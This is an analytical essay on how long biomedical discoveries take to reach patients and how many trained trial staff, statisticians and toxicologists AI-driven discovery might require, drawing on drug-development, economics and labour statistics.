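Medical researchers often repeat that evidence takes an average of 17 years to reach patients. In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that few measured the same thing. Three earlier works had arrived at 17 years, but *How long does biomedical research take?* points out that they covered different, partly overlapping parts of the process.

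One of the three studies added up delays from separate studies to estimate the time from original research to use in practice. Another traced papers on the care of newborn babies back through four generations of citations, which spanned 13 to 21 years depending on the treatment. The third measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale. Morris and colleagues list its average as 12 years and its range as 10 to 17, so 17 years is the longest time in that study.

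Adding up typical delays can give the wrong total even when each figure is accurate. In a study of AIDS trials, the median time was 2.6 years from registration to completion, 1.4 years from completion to submission to a journal, and 0.8 years from submission to publication. These add up to 4.8 years, but the median time from registration to publication was 5.5 years, because medians of parts don't generally add up to the median of the whole. The 17-year total, which came from adding up separate delays, also didn't allow for the variation in one stage, which could take anywhere from 6 to 13 years. Allowing for it gives a range of 17 to 23 years.

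The studies' end points are also a problem, because many stopped at the publication of a paper or guideline and only one followed research into actual use. A doctor may ignore a guideline for years, or use a treatment long before any evidence supports it. Doctors widely gave lidocaine to prevent irregular heartbeats after heart attacks for 25 years without evidence that it worked, so a longer lag would have been better for those patients.

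Morris and colleagues conclude that the figure for the delay is too poor to show where time could be saved, not that the delay is short. The length of the delay matters a great deal to funders. Two of Morris's team had helped estimate that British heart research returned 9 percent a year in better health, assuming a 17-year delay. The return would be 13 percent with a 10-year delay and only 6 percent with a 25-year delay.

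### Promising findings that nobody tested

In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues started with discoveries, so they could include those that never became treatments. Studies that work backwards from successful treatments miss these. They picked 101 articles, published in six leading journals between 1979 and 1983, that clearly promised a new treatment or way of preventing disease. The six journals published 25,190 articles in those years, according to *Network and Systems Medicine*.

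*Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* reports that by 2003, researchers had published randomised trials of only 27 of the 101 technologies. Nineteen had a favourable result in at least one trial. Five were in licensed use, and one was in wide use.

*Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* describes a separate study by Contopoulos-Ioannidis, which started with famous results in patients and found a median of 24 years from the first discovery to the first highly cited human study. That figure covers only discoveries that succeeded, so it doesn't predict how long a promising new molecule will take to become a treatment. The most likely outcome for such a molecule is that nobody will ever test it in a trial.

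A long lag does not show that many people were at work during it. Nigeria's 171-year lag in adopting steamships, for example, does not mean that Nigerians spent that time preparing for them. For 74 of the 101 findings, no randomised trial was published for two decades, so trial physicians and statisticians had little or no work to do on them. Scientists may have kept studying some of these findings in the laboratory, but others probably received no further study.

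Findings were about ten times as likely to reach tests in people if one of the original authors worked in industry. Companies may have hired scientists who were working on the most practical ideas, so this doesn't prove that industry involvement caused the difference. But it fits the view that a finding needs someone with a reason to pay for the next step.

Choosing better treatments to test in people could also help. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a review of 1,026 possible stroke treatments tested in animals. Those that went on to human trials had protected animals' brains no better than the rest. An AI system that just ranked the candidates by the existing evidence might have chosen at least as well, though poor animal tests would still have limited how well any system could choose.

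### Covid-19 vaccines in under a year

In June 2020, *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* discussed how the usual 17 years from research to use might shrink to 17 months. The first thoroughly tested vaccine took less than 11 months, from January 10–11, 2020, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, to December 2, when Britain authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech. Companies and governments saved much of the time by doing steps in parallel that they usually do one after another.

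| Step | Usual practice | Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal tests | Companies finish the main ones before the first human trial | Some ran alongside the first human trials |
| Human trials | Each phase ends before the next begins, often with a long gap | Phases overlapped, and Pfizer combined them in one trial |
| Manufacture | Companies wait for good results before expanding production | Companies made millions of doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked |
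| Review | Regulators wait for a complete application | Regulators read results as they arrived |
| Purchase | Governments and insurers decide after approval | Governments ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance |

The vaccines also depended on decades of earlier work. The Pfizer vaccine contains messenger RNA, a molecule that instructs cells to make a protein, in this case the spike on the virus's surface. Researchers showed in 1990 that mouse muscle cells could make proteins from messenger RNA. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a way to stop the body's defences from reacting so strongly to the RNA. Other scientists had spent years developing the fatty capsules that carry it into cells, and researchers working on a related virus, MERS, had learned how to hold the spike in the right shape. Measured from 1990, the lag is 30 years.

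The final trial took less than four months to collect the cases it needed because Covid-19 was spreading fast. Pfizer's main analysis counted 170 cases, 162 among people who had received the placebo and 8 among people who had received the vaccine. The two groups were about equal in size, so the vaccine had prevented roughly 95 percent of cases. If infections had been a tenth as common, the company would have had to wait about ten times as long or recruit about ten times as many people.

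Public money removed much of the financial risk of making messenger-RNA vaccines against Covid-19. The US government spent about $32 billion on them up to March 2022, over 90 percent of it on buying doses. Companies could therefore build production lines before they knew whether they would have a product to sell. Few other medicines get this kind of support. Even large sums don't guarantee success, though. Scientists identified HIV in the early 1980s and still have no vaccine for it, partly because the virus mutates quickly and hides in the body's own cells.

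Many people were involved despite the short lag. Pfizer's trial enrolled more than 43,000 people at about 150 sites. If each participant took ten hours of staff time, an assumption that could easily be wrong by half, staff spent about 250 person-years on the participants alone. The estimate for the whole final trial of rentosertib, the AI-designed lung drug, was 62 person-years. Laboratories, factories and regulators also moved staff from other projects, which probably slowed those projects.

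Vaccinating the public took far more people, but many of them needed little training. Britain changed its rules so that volunteers without a medical qualification could give the injections after a short course, under professional supervision. The lag was much longer in low-income countries, mainly because richer countries had bought most of the early supply. Fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of 2021.

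### More molecules without more drugs

In the 1980s and 1990s, drug discovery changed in much the same way that AI is now changing discovery. Combinatorial chemistry let chemists combine a set of building blocks in every possible way, so that 100 blocks of one kind and 100 of another give 10,000 molecules. In high-throughput screening, robots then tested huge collections of these molecules against a protein. According to Jack Scannell, the number of molecules one chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold.

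Members of the main American drug industry association spent about $8.4 billion on research in 1990 and $26 billion in 2000, but the number of new drugs the FDA approved each year hardly changed, going from 23 to 27. After adjusting for inflation, approvals per billion dollars fell from about 2.1 to 1.0. Scannell and three colleagues named this long decline Eroom's law in 2012. Eroom is Moore spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's law, which describes how the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling.

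They offered four main explanations:

- Each new drug has to improve on all the good drugs that already exist, many of which are now cheap. They called this the "better than the Beatles" problem, since few new bands would succeed if listeners could get every Beatles record for free and never tired of them.
- Regulators demand more evidence after each safety scandal and rarely reduce their demands later.
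- Companies that are racing their rivals tend to add staff and money without checking whether the additions help.
- The industry put too much trust in testing many molecules against one protein at a time, which doesn't show whether they help patients.

Even with AI, new drugs will still have to beat existing ones. If AI mainly supplies more molecules for familiar proteins, the industry could repeat its mistake with screening. If AI predicts what will happen in patients, it could correct that mistake, because the problem was largely poor tests. So far, AI-discovered drugs have had good results in Phase 1 trials and ordinary results in Phase 2. That better fits the possibility that AI is mainly supplying more molecules, but many of those drugs came from AI systems that are now several years old.

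Eroom's law gives some support to the idea that jobs can increase along with the number of drug candidates. Research spending tripled in the 1990s, and much of it paid for staff. But the 800-fold increase in molecules per chemist did not produce nearly as large an increase in trials. Companies discarded almost all the additional molecules in the laboratory, where machines did most of the testing.

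The number of new drugs per dollar stopped falling around 2010, which is a good reason not to treat Eroom's law as a law of nature. Scannell and others have linked the improvement partly to better genetic evidence about which proteins matter in a disease, and partly to more work on rare diseases, where trials are usually smaller.

### What has followed AlphaFold

Working out one protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In July 2021 DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) released the code for AlphaFold 2, an AI model that predicts these shapes, along with a free database of its predictions. A year later the database covered about 200 million proteins. Two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024.

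Scientists adopted AlphaFold almost immediately because they needed only a web browser to look up a protein. Laboratories have continued to determine structures by experiment, adding about 14,000 to the main public archive in 2020, and the annual number had not fallen by 2024. Predictions often help researchers interpret their measurements, but they still need experiments to see how a protein moves or binds to a drug. AlphaFold may have reduced the work per structure without reducing the number of structural biologists.

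New medicines have been slower to appear. In 2023 Insilico Medicine and its partners reported using a predicted structure to look for drugs against CDK20, a protein linked to liver cancer. Within 30 days, and after making only seven compounds, they found a molecule that bound weakly to the protein. A second round produced one that bound about 16 times more tightly. The search was fast, but safety tests and human trials would still have to follow.

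The structure of a protein was also only one of many things drug companies didn't know. If finding it takes one year of a 14-year project, using AlphaFold to eliminate that year would shorten the project by only 7 percent. The benefit could be much larger for proteins whose structure nobody had been able to determine, because AlphaFold might make possible a project that wouldn't otherwise have started.

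By the end of 2026, the AlphaFold database had been available for less than five and a half years. A drug that began with one of its predictions would normally still be in the laboratory or in early trials, so the lack of an approved drug is almost no evidence that AlphaFold has failed to speed up medicine. The number of people using it is not evidence that it has done so, either.

### Does AI have to follow the same path?

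Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known argument about AI based on these histories. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they place AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which were transformative but spread at a speed that people and organisations could manage. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products that use them, and getting those products into widespread use. They expect the last step to take decades, particularly where mistakes can kill.

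One example is a tool for warning doctors about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, made by the hospital software company Epic. When researchers tested it at a hospital, it missed about two thirds of cases. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its warnings came only after the doctor had noticed the problem. Hospitals have good reason to adopt such tools cautiously.

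Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against judging adoption by the number of users. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. Those numbers are out of date, and far more people now use AI for much longer tasks. But counting users still doesn't show how much they use AI, just as counting factories with electric motors would have included those whose owners bought a few and kept their shafts.

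Critics object that AI doesn't need new wires, roads or buildings. It reaches people through phones and computers they already own, and an improved model can reach all its users on the same day. The figures from Fink and colleagues support this objection for digital products. Countries adopted the internet after 6 years on average and 4G after 2. However, 4G could build on earlier mobile networks, and its figure measures how many people live within reach of a signal, not how many use it.

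The same data show that past lags are an unreliable guide to new ones. Fink and colleagues fitted a trend line to the lags, which shrink by about 1.1 percent for each later year of invention. The line predicts a typical lag of about eight years for a technology invented in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. It predicts 14 years for one invented in 1973, which matches personal computers and mobile phones, which they also date to 1973, but electric cars took 37 years. For 4G it predicts almost ten years, about five times the actual lag.

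An AI assistant that reads X-rays or drafts reports is more like the personal computer, while a battery material that AI discovers is more like the electric car. People who say AI spreads quickly and people who say its discoveries spread slowly could therefore both be right.

The more serious objection is that AI can do the adapting itself. When factories electrified, engineers had to learn the new system, draw up new layouts and train everyone else. An AI system can already rewrite old software to work with new software, prepare training materials and answer employees' questions at any hour. Better AI would therefore shorten its own adoption lag, whereas better electric motors could not. This would also weaken the case for jobs, since adapting an organisation is work that people expect trained staff to do.

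*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply in a personal newsletter, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't affect whether they are right.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the argument while taking rapid progress in AI more seriously. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but still think the pace of change in society will depend more on people and organisations. They also see a growing gap between tasks where a computer can check the answer and open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. If that gap persists, AI will be better at converting a hospital's software than at deciding how its doctors and nurses should divide their work. The three have just founded a research organisation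 to study such obstacles, so they have a professional interest in their being important, but they also say that many should be removed.

Drug trials are their main example. They reject the prediction that superintelligent AI will quickly cure nearly all diseases, but they also criticise people who say only that trials take years. They want to know what prevents computer models from replacing some tests, and how regulators could work differently. The answers would affect staffing as well as speed. If regulators accepted a computer model in place of a trial, both the lag and the number of trial staff needed would fall. If companies ran more phases at the same time, as they did for Covid-19, the lag would fall but they would need more trial staff at once.

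## Estimating how many trained people are needed

The number of people needed to test AI's discoveries depends on how many candidates somebody tests, how much work each one takes and how much of that work AI does:

people needed = candidates tested per year × hours of work per candidate × share of hours not done by AI / hours in a working year

Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 proteins a year and each takes 17 hours of work. If each person works 1,700 hours a year, the laboratory needs ten people. If AI and robots take over half the work, it needs five. If it also tests five times as many proteins, it needs 25.

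If the number of breakthroughs tested is multiplied by g and AI does a share a of the work, the number of people needed is multiplied by g × (1 − a). More people are needed than before only if a is less than 1 − 1/g.

| Growth in candidates tested | Share of work at which AI cancels out the growth |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 50% |
| 5-fold | 80% |
| 10-fold | 90% |
| 100-fold | 99% |

The number of people needed depends on both how much the work grows and what share of it AI does, so either figure alone can mislead. If AI does three quarters of the work but the amount of work grows eightfold, the number of jobs would double. If AI does 95 percent, even tenfold growth would leave half as many jobs as before.

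The table assumes that each candidate takes as many hours as before, but this hasn't been true of drug trials. *Price Indexes for Clinical Trial Research* reports that the work trials demanded of hospitals and clinics more than doubled between 1989 and 2011. If hours per candidate doubled again while the number of candidates grew fivefold, AI would have to do 90 percent of the work, rather than 80 percent, to keep people's total hours from rising. Hours could also fall without AI if trials collected less data. A study led by Kenneth Getz of Tufts University found that about a third of the data collected in trials may be unnecessary, according to Fierce Biotech.

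People also have to check what AI does. Suppose AI takes over 90 percent of the work, but people spend one hour checking for every ten hours it replaces. People would still work 19 percent of the original hours, so tenfold growth in testing would need almost twice as many people as before.

### Low, middle and high estimates for drug trials

The number of people who take part in drug trials is fairly well known. *Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a study for the US health department, estimated averages across 13 areas of medicine. The last row of the table is the product of the three rows above it.

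| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a candidate gets this far | 100% | 60% | 22% |
| Trials for each candidate that does | 1.71 | 1.52 | 2.66 |
| Participants per trial | 51 | 235 | 630 |
| Expected participants per candidate entering Phase 1 | 87 | 215 | 362 |

That makes an average of about 660 participants for each candidate that enters Phase 1, including the many that fail. At Sertkaya and Berger's average costs per participant, trials for those 660 people cost about $39 million in 2018 dollars.

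Cancer drugs need more trial patients. *Patient Participation in Clinical Trials of Oncology Drugs and Biologics Preceding Approval* (Hutchinson, Carlisle and colleagues, 2021) counts 158,810 patients in trials of 120 cancer drugs, or about 1,320 per drug. Only 13 of the drugs were approved within eight years, so there were more than 12,000 patients per approval. The count starts with the first trial of whether a drug works, so 1,320 is probably too many for a drug just entering Phase 1, but it is reasonable as a high estimate.

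Data on staff hours are much harder to find. *Development and initial psychometric properties of the Research Complexity Index* notes that few quantitative models exist for staffing clinical studies, and drug companies rarely publish how many people each trial employs. Most of the available figures come from universities.

The low estimate uses 41 hours per participant, from *Integrating shared decision-making into primary care*, which describes a small trial without a drug. Its staff worked 6,217 hours for the 151 people who completed it, and spent 86 percent of that time on phone calls. Some drug trials took less staff time per participant. *Retrospective assessment of resource use and costs in two investigator-initiated randomized trials* (2018) reports 2,897 working days for a trial of prednisone in pneumonia with about 785 participants, and 798 for a trial of a worm treatment with about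 480. That is roughly 30 and 13 hours per participant. But those patients took the drugs for a week or less, while many company trials treat people for months.

The middle estimate starts from *Comparative costs and activity from a sample of UK clinical trials units* (Hind, Reeves and colleagues, 2017), in which five university units budgeted for the same imaginary trial, lasting five and a half years at 20 centres. The units that employed their own statisticians budgeted for 2.0 to 3.0 full-time posts to coordinate it. The plan implies about 280 participants, so coordination would take 67 to 100 hours for each. Adding 72 hours for hospital staff, the figure assumed for patients' visits in the trial of rentosertib, the lung drug designed with AI, brings the total to roughly 150 hours per participant.

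For the high estimate, the 62 person-years assumed for rentosertib's 320 patients work out at about 330 hours each.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants per candidate | 660 | 660 | 1,320 |
| Staff hours per participant | 41 | 150 | 330 |
| Person-years per candidate | 16 | 58 | 256 |
| Person-years per 100 candidates | 1,600 | 5,800 | 26,000 |

Trial costs provide a rough check on these estimates. If employing one person for a year costs $150,000, staff cost about $3,600 per participant in the low estimate, $13,000 in the middle one and $29,000 in the high one. Sertkaya and Berger estimate the total cost at $53,000 to $81,000 per participant, depending on the phase. Scans, laboratory tests, overheads and contractors' profits explain part of the gap between staff costs and the total, but in the low estimate the gap is too large for them to plausibly explain. Staffing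 in company trials is probably between the middle and high estimates.

Now suppose that companies test 500 candidates instead of 100.

| Person-years needed | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 candidates, today's methods | 1,600 | 5,800 | 26,000 |
| 500 candidates, AI does half the work | 4,000 | 15,000 | 64,000 |
| 500 candidates, AI does 80 percent | 1,600 | 5,800 | 26,000 |
| 500 candidates, AI does 90 percent | 800 | 2,900 | 13,000 |

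The high estimate is 16 times the low one, so a forecast of the number of jobs is not very reliable. The direction of change is the same in all three columns because it depends only on growth and AI's share of the work.

The amount of desk work gives some idea of what that share could be. Monitoring and central work made up 40 of the 62 person-years assumed for rentosertib. If AI did 90 percent of that work and 10 percent of the hospital work, it would do 62 percent of the total, and the number of staff needed would stay the same only if companies ran about 2.6 times as many trials. Hospital staff would then do 83 percent of the remaining work, up from 35 percent.

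*Resource use and costs of investigator-sponsored randomized clinical trials*, which covers 93 academic trials, gives a similar impression of how much desk work trials involve. Planning typically accounted for 27.5 percent of the cost and finishing up for 12.7 percent. The largest item was writing the protocol, the detailed plan of the trial, which a language model can help with. Estimates made in advance may be far too low. Of the 66 trials with a known original budget, 70 percent overspent by more than half.

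An average can hide large differences between jobs. In the units that Hind and colleagues studied, a trial typically paid for about a third of a junior statistician's time and a twentieth of a senior one's. If AI did all the junior's work, it would take about seven times as many trials to employ the same number of statisticians. The nurses who see patients could keep their jobs without that increase.

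### When money limits the number of tests

The formula counts only candidates that are tested, and someone has to pay for each test. At $39 million per candidate, a budget of $3.9 billion a year pays for 100. If AI raises the number of promising candidates from 100 to 1,000 and the budget stays the same, companies still test 100 and trial clinics hire no extra staff.

If tests become cheaper, the same budget pays for more of them, but the effect on jobs depends on which cost falls. In the middle estimate, staff account for about $8.7 million of the $39 million cost. The table shows what the same $3.9 billion would buy, ignoring the cost of the AI.

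| | Cost per candidate | Candidates tested | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's methods | $39.0 million | 100 | 5,800 |
| AI halves staff hours | $34.6 million | 113 | 3,300 |
| All other costs halve | $23.9 million | 163 | 9,500 |

Saving labour therefore removes 44 percent of the jobs, even though companies test more drugs. Even if wages were the only cost, halving the hours needed to test each drug would double the number of drugs tested and leave employment unchanged. Cheaper scans, laboratory tests and supplies would create jobs, because companies could spend more of the budget on staff. With a fixed budget, AI that saves labour can't increase the number of testing jobs unless it also makes something else cheaper.

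### Would cheaper tests attract more money?

Budgets may grow because tests become cheaper. Economists call demand elastic if a fall in price raises the quantity people buy by a larger percentage, so that they spend more in total. When air fares fell, for example, people who had never flown began to fly, and those who already flew began to fly more often.

*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) uses the elasticity of demand to explain why some jobs grew along with productivity. The United States had 11 times as many programmers and 8 times as many airline pilots in 2020 as in 1970, although better tools had made both far more productive. The population grew by only 60 percent over the same period. Demand for food is inelastic because people don't eat much more when it gets cheaper, and the number of farm jobs fell by three quarters between 1940 and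 2020.

These histories show that jobs can grow despite large gains in productivity, but not that the gains caused the growth. By 2020 people had found uses for computers that hardly anyone had imagined in 1970, and Americans had become richer, which could also explain the growth. The programmer figure also ends before AI could write much code. US rules require at least two pilots on every airliner, however good the autopilot is, so more flights still mean more pilots. Trials have similar rules, such as requiring a responsible physician at each hospital.

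Elastic demand helps a profession only while its members still do part of the work. Cuéllar and colleagues also report that the number of typists fell about 50-fold over the same half-century, and the number of telephone operators about 300-fold. Americans surely wrote and phoned far more in 2020 than in 1970, so a lack of demand can't explain these declines. Instead, lawyers and other office workers began typing for themselves, and machines connected the calls.

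If AI halves the staff hours needed for drug trials, the cost per candidate falls by only 11 percent in the middle estimate, because most of the money goes on other things. To keep the same number of staff, companies would have to respond to that saving by testing twice as many drugs, and very few buyers react so strongly to a lower price.

Better drug candidates are a more plausible reason for growth, because they make investors more willing to pay for trials. Cuéllar and colleagues believe that demand for healthcare in general is elastic, and point to shortages of doctors and nurses. But they don't estimate how many more drug trials companies would pay for, and this argument depends on that number.

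### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a calculation helps less than people expect, because the other parts take as long as before. If a part that takes up a fraction p of the time becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, and discovery is a third of that. If AI made discovery instant, the other eight years would remain, so the whole process would be only 1.5 times faster. Making discovery ten times faster would already cut the total to 8.4 years, so making it instant would save only about five more months.

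Sertkaya and Berger's averages give a smaller gain. A successful drug takes about 117 months from early research to approval, allowing for overlapping phases, and 31 of those months come before the first trial in people. Eliminating those 31 months would make the process 1.4 times faster. Halving the time for trials and review instead would make it almost 1.6 times faster.

Amdahl's law assumes that speeding up one part doesn't change the others. But a better drug could need a smaller trial, and companies can also run steps in parallel, as they did with Covid-19 vaccines. The law also describes only the time one project takes, not the number of projects. Instant discovery could supply a hundred drugs instead of one, and each would still spend seven years in trials and review.

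Automating discovery can increase testing's share of jobs without adding any testing jobs, so Amdahl's law alone doesn't show that testing will need more people. Suppose discovery employs 100 people and testing employs 200, and AI replaces all 100 in discovery. Testing's share of the jobs rises from two thirds to 100%, but it still employs 200 people.

### Tasks that resist automation

In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published a model that applies a similar idea to whole economies. Machines take over a growing share of tasks, but the tasks that remain can hold growth back, however productive the machines become. If AI automates everything, including coming up with new ideas, growth can explode. The model takes the pace of automation as given.

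Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build on this work and use American data. They call the remaining tasks weak links. In their model, output depends on many tasks, and a number σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one can make up for less of another. They set σ below 1, which means that even an infinite amount of one task can't replace the others. If σ is one half, the formula is

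output = 1 / (w₁/Y₁ + w₂/Y₂ + w₃/Y₃ + …)

where Y is how much of each task gets done and w is its weight. This has the same form as Amdahl's law. With discovery, testing and manufacture equally important, unlimited discovery raises output 1.5 times.

People can change jobs, though. If everyone who used to work on discovery moved to testing and manufacture, each would grow by half, and output would rise 2.25 times. How much of that gain a country gets, and how soon, depends on how easily workers can switch, for example from medicinal chemist to trial nurse or process engineer.

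Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their later productivity growth. In their simulation of a future where AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead starts to behave like the computer industry, where automation has been fastest, incomes become infinite around 2060. Infinite incomes are impossible, but the difference between the two results shows how strongly growth depends on the pace of automation. Growth speeds up in both simulations, but it becomes explosive only once machines do the last of the "weak links", the tasks that limit how much the rest of the economy can produce.

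The numbers are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each historical period, an unusual step that they call "heroic". Their model also has a fixed set of tasks, so progress consists of finding new ways to do them.

Charles Jones applies the argument to research in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Computers can invert a matrix, a standard calculation, almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He thinks growth will speed up only after AI has taken over the vast majority of such tasks. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) points out that this is compatible with very rapid progress in AI, which Jones also expects.

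The main objection is that AI will take over the remaining tasks too, and sooner than Jones assumes. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), considers much of Jones's reasoning sensible but expects economic growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, whereas Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13 percent. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to weak links, which economists regard as a serious constraint. Both sides can accept the formula and still disagree about how long people will outperform machines at the last few tasks.

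Whether testing jobs grow or shrink depends on the same point of disagreement. Suppose the number of candidates tested grows by 20 percent a year. If the share of the work done by people shrinks by 10 percent a year, the number of people employed grows by 8 percent a year and more than doubles in ten years. If that share shrinks by 20 percent a year, the number employed falls by a third over the same period. Jobs could also rise before they fall. If testing doubles while AI does a fifth of the work, employment grows by 60 percent. If testing later reaches ten times its original level and AI does 95 percent of the work, employment falls to half its original level.

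The weak-links model can't predict unemployment because it assumes firms use all available labour. It suggests that people will move into the tasks machines do badly, but those tasks might not require much training. For example, the last weak link in a trial could be a statistician's judgement or the help a frail patient needs to get onto a set of scales.

### Checking as the scarce resource

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) identify people's capacity to check what AI produces as a weak link. They compare the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. Computing is quickly getting cheaper, but a person can read only so much in a day, and some results take years to appear. The researchers therefore expect a growing gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check.

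They sort work by these two costs. Tasks that are cheap to automate are safe to hand over to AI if the output is also cheap to verify. If verification is too expensive, they are dangerous, because a firm may profit from using the output anyway while others bear the harm. Proofs in Lean are clearly in the safe group. A new drug would be in the dangerous group if its maker could sell it untested, but the law forbids that.

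Catalini and colleagues come closer than any other economists to arguing that AI's discoveries will need many people to check them, but they don't predict many jobs. They expect firms to use people to set goals, check the results and take responsibility for them, while machines do the work in between. They describe the group of people who check as shrinking and overstretched. Checking can be essential and well paid while employing few people, and firms that release unchecked work employ even fewer.

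Catalini and colleagues' argument depends on verification staying expensive. Having AI do the verification could lower the cost, but they warn that this creates false confidence, because AI systems tend to share blind spots. Suppose one AI checker misses 10 percent of errors. Adding a second checker that also misses 10 percent, but independently of the first, would reduce the misses to 1 percent. If the second misses exactly the same errors as the first, 10 percent still get through, even though two systems have approved the work.

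The warning is a good reason not to have one language model approve another's summary of a safety report. It applies much less to different kinds of checks, such as Lean's kernel or a machine that measures whether a protein binds, because these don't share Claude's blind spots. AI can also write the code or run the robot that carries out such a check, which makes verification cheaper without requiring anyone to trust an AI system's assessment.

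You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, give a formula for the shortage of checking in scientific publishing:

verification pressure = claims per year × cost of settling one claim / checking capacity per year

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers and checking whether each one is right takes 40 hours, or 40,000 hours in total. If reviewers have 10,000 hours between them, the pressure (hours needed divided by hours available) is 4, and they can properly check only a quarter of the papers. In the model, they judge the others by superficial signs such as polished writing or small gains on a benchmark, so researchers have less reason to make sure their results are true.

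You et al. propose using AI to increase checking capacity, for example by testing whether a paper's code does what the paper claims. If AI supplied the missing 30,000 hours, the conference could check every paper with the same reviewers. In their model, the conference does not hire anyone when pressure rises, which is realistic because most reviewers are unpaid. A shortage of checking can therefore last for years and do real damage without creating any jobs.

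### How long it takes to train someone

Even where there is money to hire, there may not yet be people with the right training. The table gives rough figures for the usual training routes in the United States.

| Job | Usual preparation after secondary school | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist physician who leads trials | College, medical school, specialist training in hospitals | 11 to 15 |
| Toxicologist who directs safety studies | College, doctorate, several years of supervised work | 10 to 13 |
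| Biostatistician or health economist | College, then a master's degree or doctorate | 6 to 10 |
| Process engineer | College, then two to four years in a plant | 6 to 8 |
| Research nurse | Nursing degree, then experience on a ward | 4 to 6 |
| Trial coordinator | Often college, then up to two years on the job | 4 to 6 |

Suppose a country has 1,000 toxicologists who each work for 30 years after qualifying. About 33 retire each year, and 33 new ones replace them. If demand doubles and universities double their intake, the number of toxicologists stays the same for about eight years, because that is how long a college graduate takes to qualify. After that the total grows by 33 a year, so 20 years after the decision there are only about 1,400. Employers can attract people from related jobs or from abroad in the meantime, and pay will rise. But the shortage gives employers a stronger reason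 to automate, so the jobs may no longer exist by the time the additional students qualify.

The opposite problem, which Catalini and colleagues call the "Missing Junior Loop", is that employers may train too few people. People become experts largely by doing routine work under supervision, and AI often takes over that work first. Replacing juniors with AI can make sense for each employer, because a junior who has learned the job may leave for a competitor. But if every employer does it, fewer experts will be available later.

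The harm would take a long time to show. If employers halved the number of junior toxicology posts today, the country would still have 1,000 experts in eight years, because the people already in training would keep qualifying. It would then lose about 17 a year and have 800 left by year 20. If employers noticed the decline in year 12 and restored the posts, the first additional experts would qualify in year 20. There would still be enough experts if AI had meanwhile reduced the need for them by more than a fifth.

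Junior statisticians look especially at risk of being replaced by AI. In the British units, they did most of the statistical work on a typical trial, which is largely writing code, running analyses and drafting reports. A unit could give this work to AI and keep its senior statisticians, but it would then have nobody to replace them when they retired. Junior doctors and nurses are safer because hospitals need them to look after patients, whatever happens to trials.

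Catalini and colleagues also think AI could shorten training through simulated practice. A trainee might work through a hundred past trials with hidden flaws in a few months, while a junior on the job would see only a handful. This could help statisticians and toxicologists fairly soon, because employers mostly decide when a trainee is ready. It would take longer to increase the number of doctors, because specialists must train for a minimum number of years and the authorities would have to change that rule first.

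## What has happened so far to jobs in this work

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives detailed figures on many of the occupations that test discoveries and put them to use. These are the newest official US figures, and they come from an annual survey of employers and describe May 2025.

| Occupation | Employees | Mean pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| Medical scientists | 172,340 | $116,840 |
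| Statisticians | 29,030 | $115,700 |
| Biological technicians | 69,620 | $61,380 |
| Chemical technicians | 57,540 | $63,900 |
| Materials scientists | 8,470 | $126,180 |
| Materials engineers | 22,770 | $120,250 |
| Chemical engineers | 21,070 | $129,980 |
| Compliance officers | 417,070 | $88,400 |
| All occupations | 155,495,730 | $69,770 |

Medical scientists are the closest match to the people who test drugs. They include toxicologists and clinical pharmacologists, and typically have a doctorate or a medical degree, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical Scientists*. The bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* counted 136,620 of them, up 26 percent from two years earlier.

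The increase may be partly an artefact, which would make it weaker support than it appears for the prediction that AI's discoveries will need many trained people. It is twice the growth that the same agency expects over the next ten years. Employers choose the official category for each of their staff, so a few large ones could have changed the total by classifying people differently. Data USA's *Medical scientists, & life scientists, all other* covers a slightly wider group and shows slower growth, from 133,336 people in 2014 to 179,636 in 2024, or about 3 percent a year. Most of that decade came before ChatGPT, so the growth can be explained without AI.

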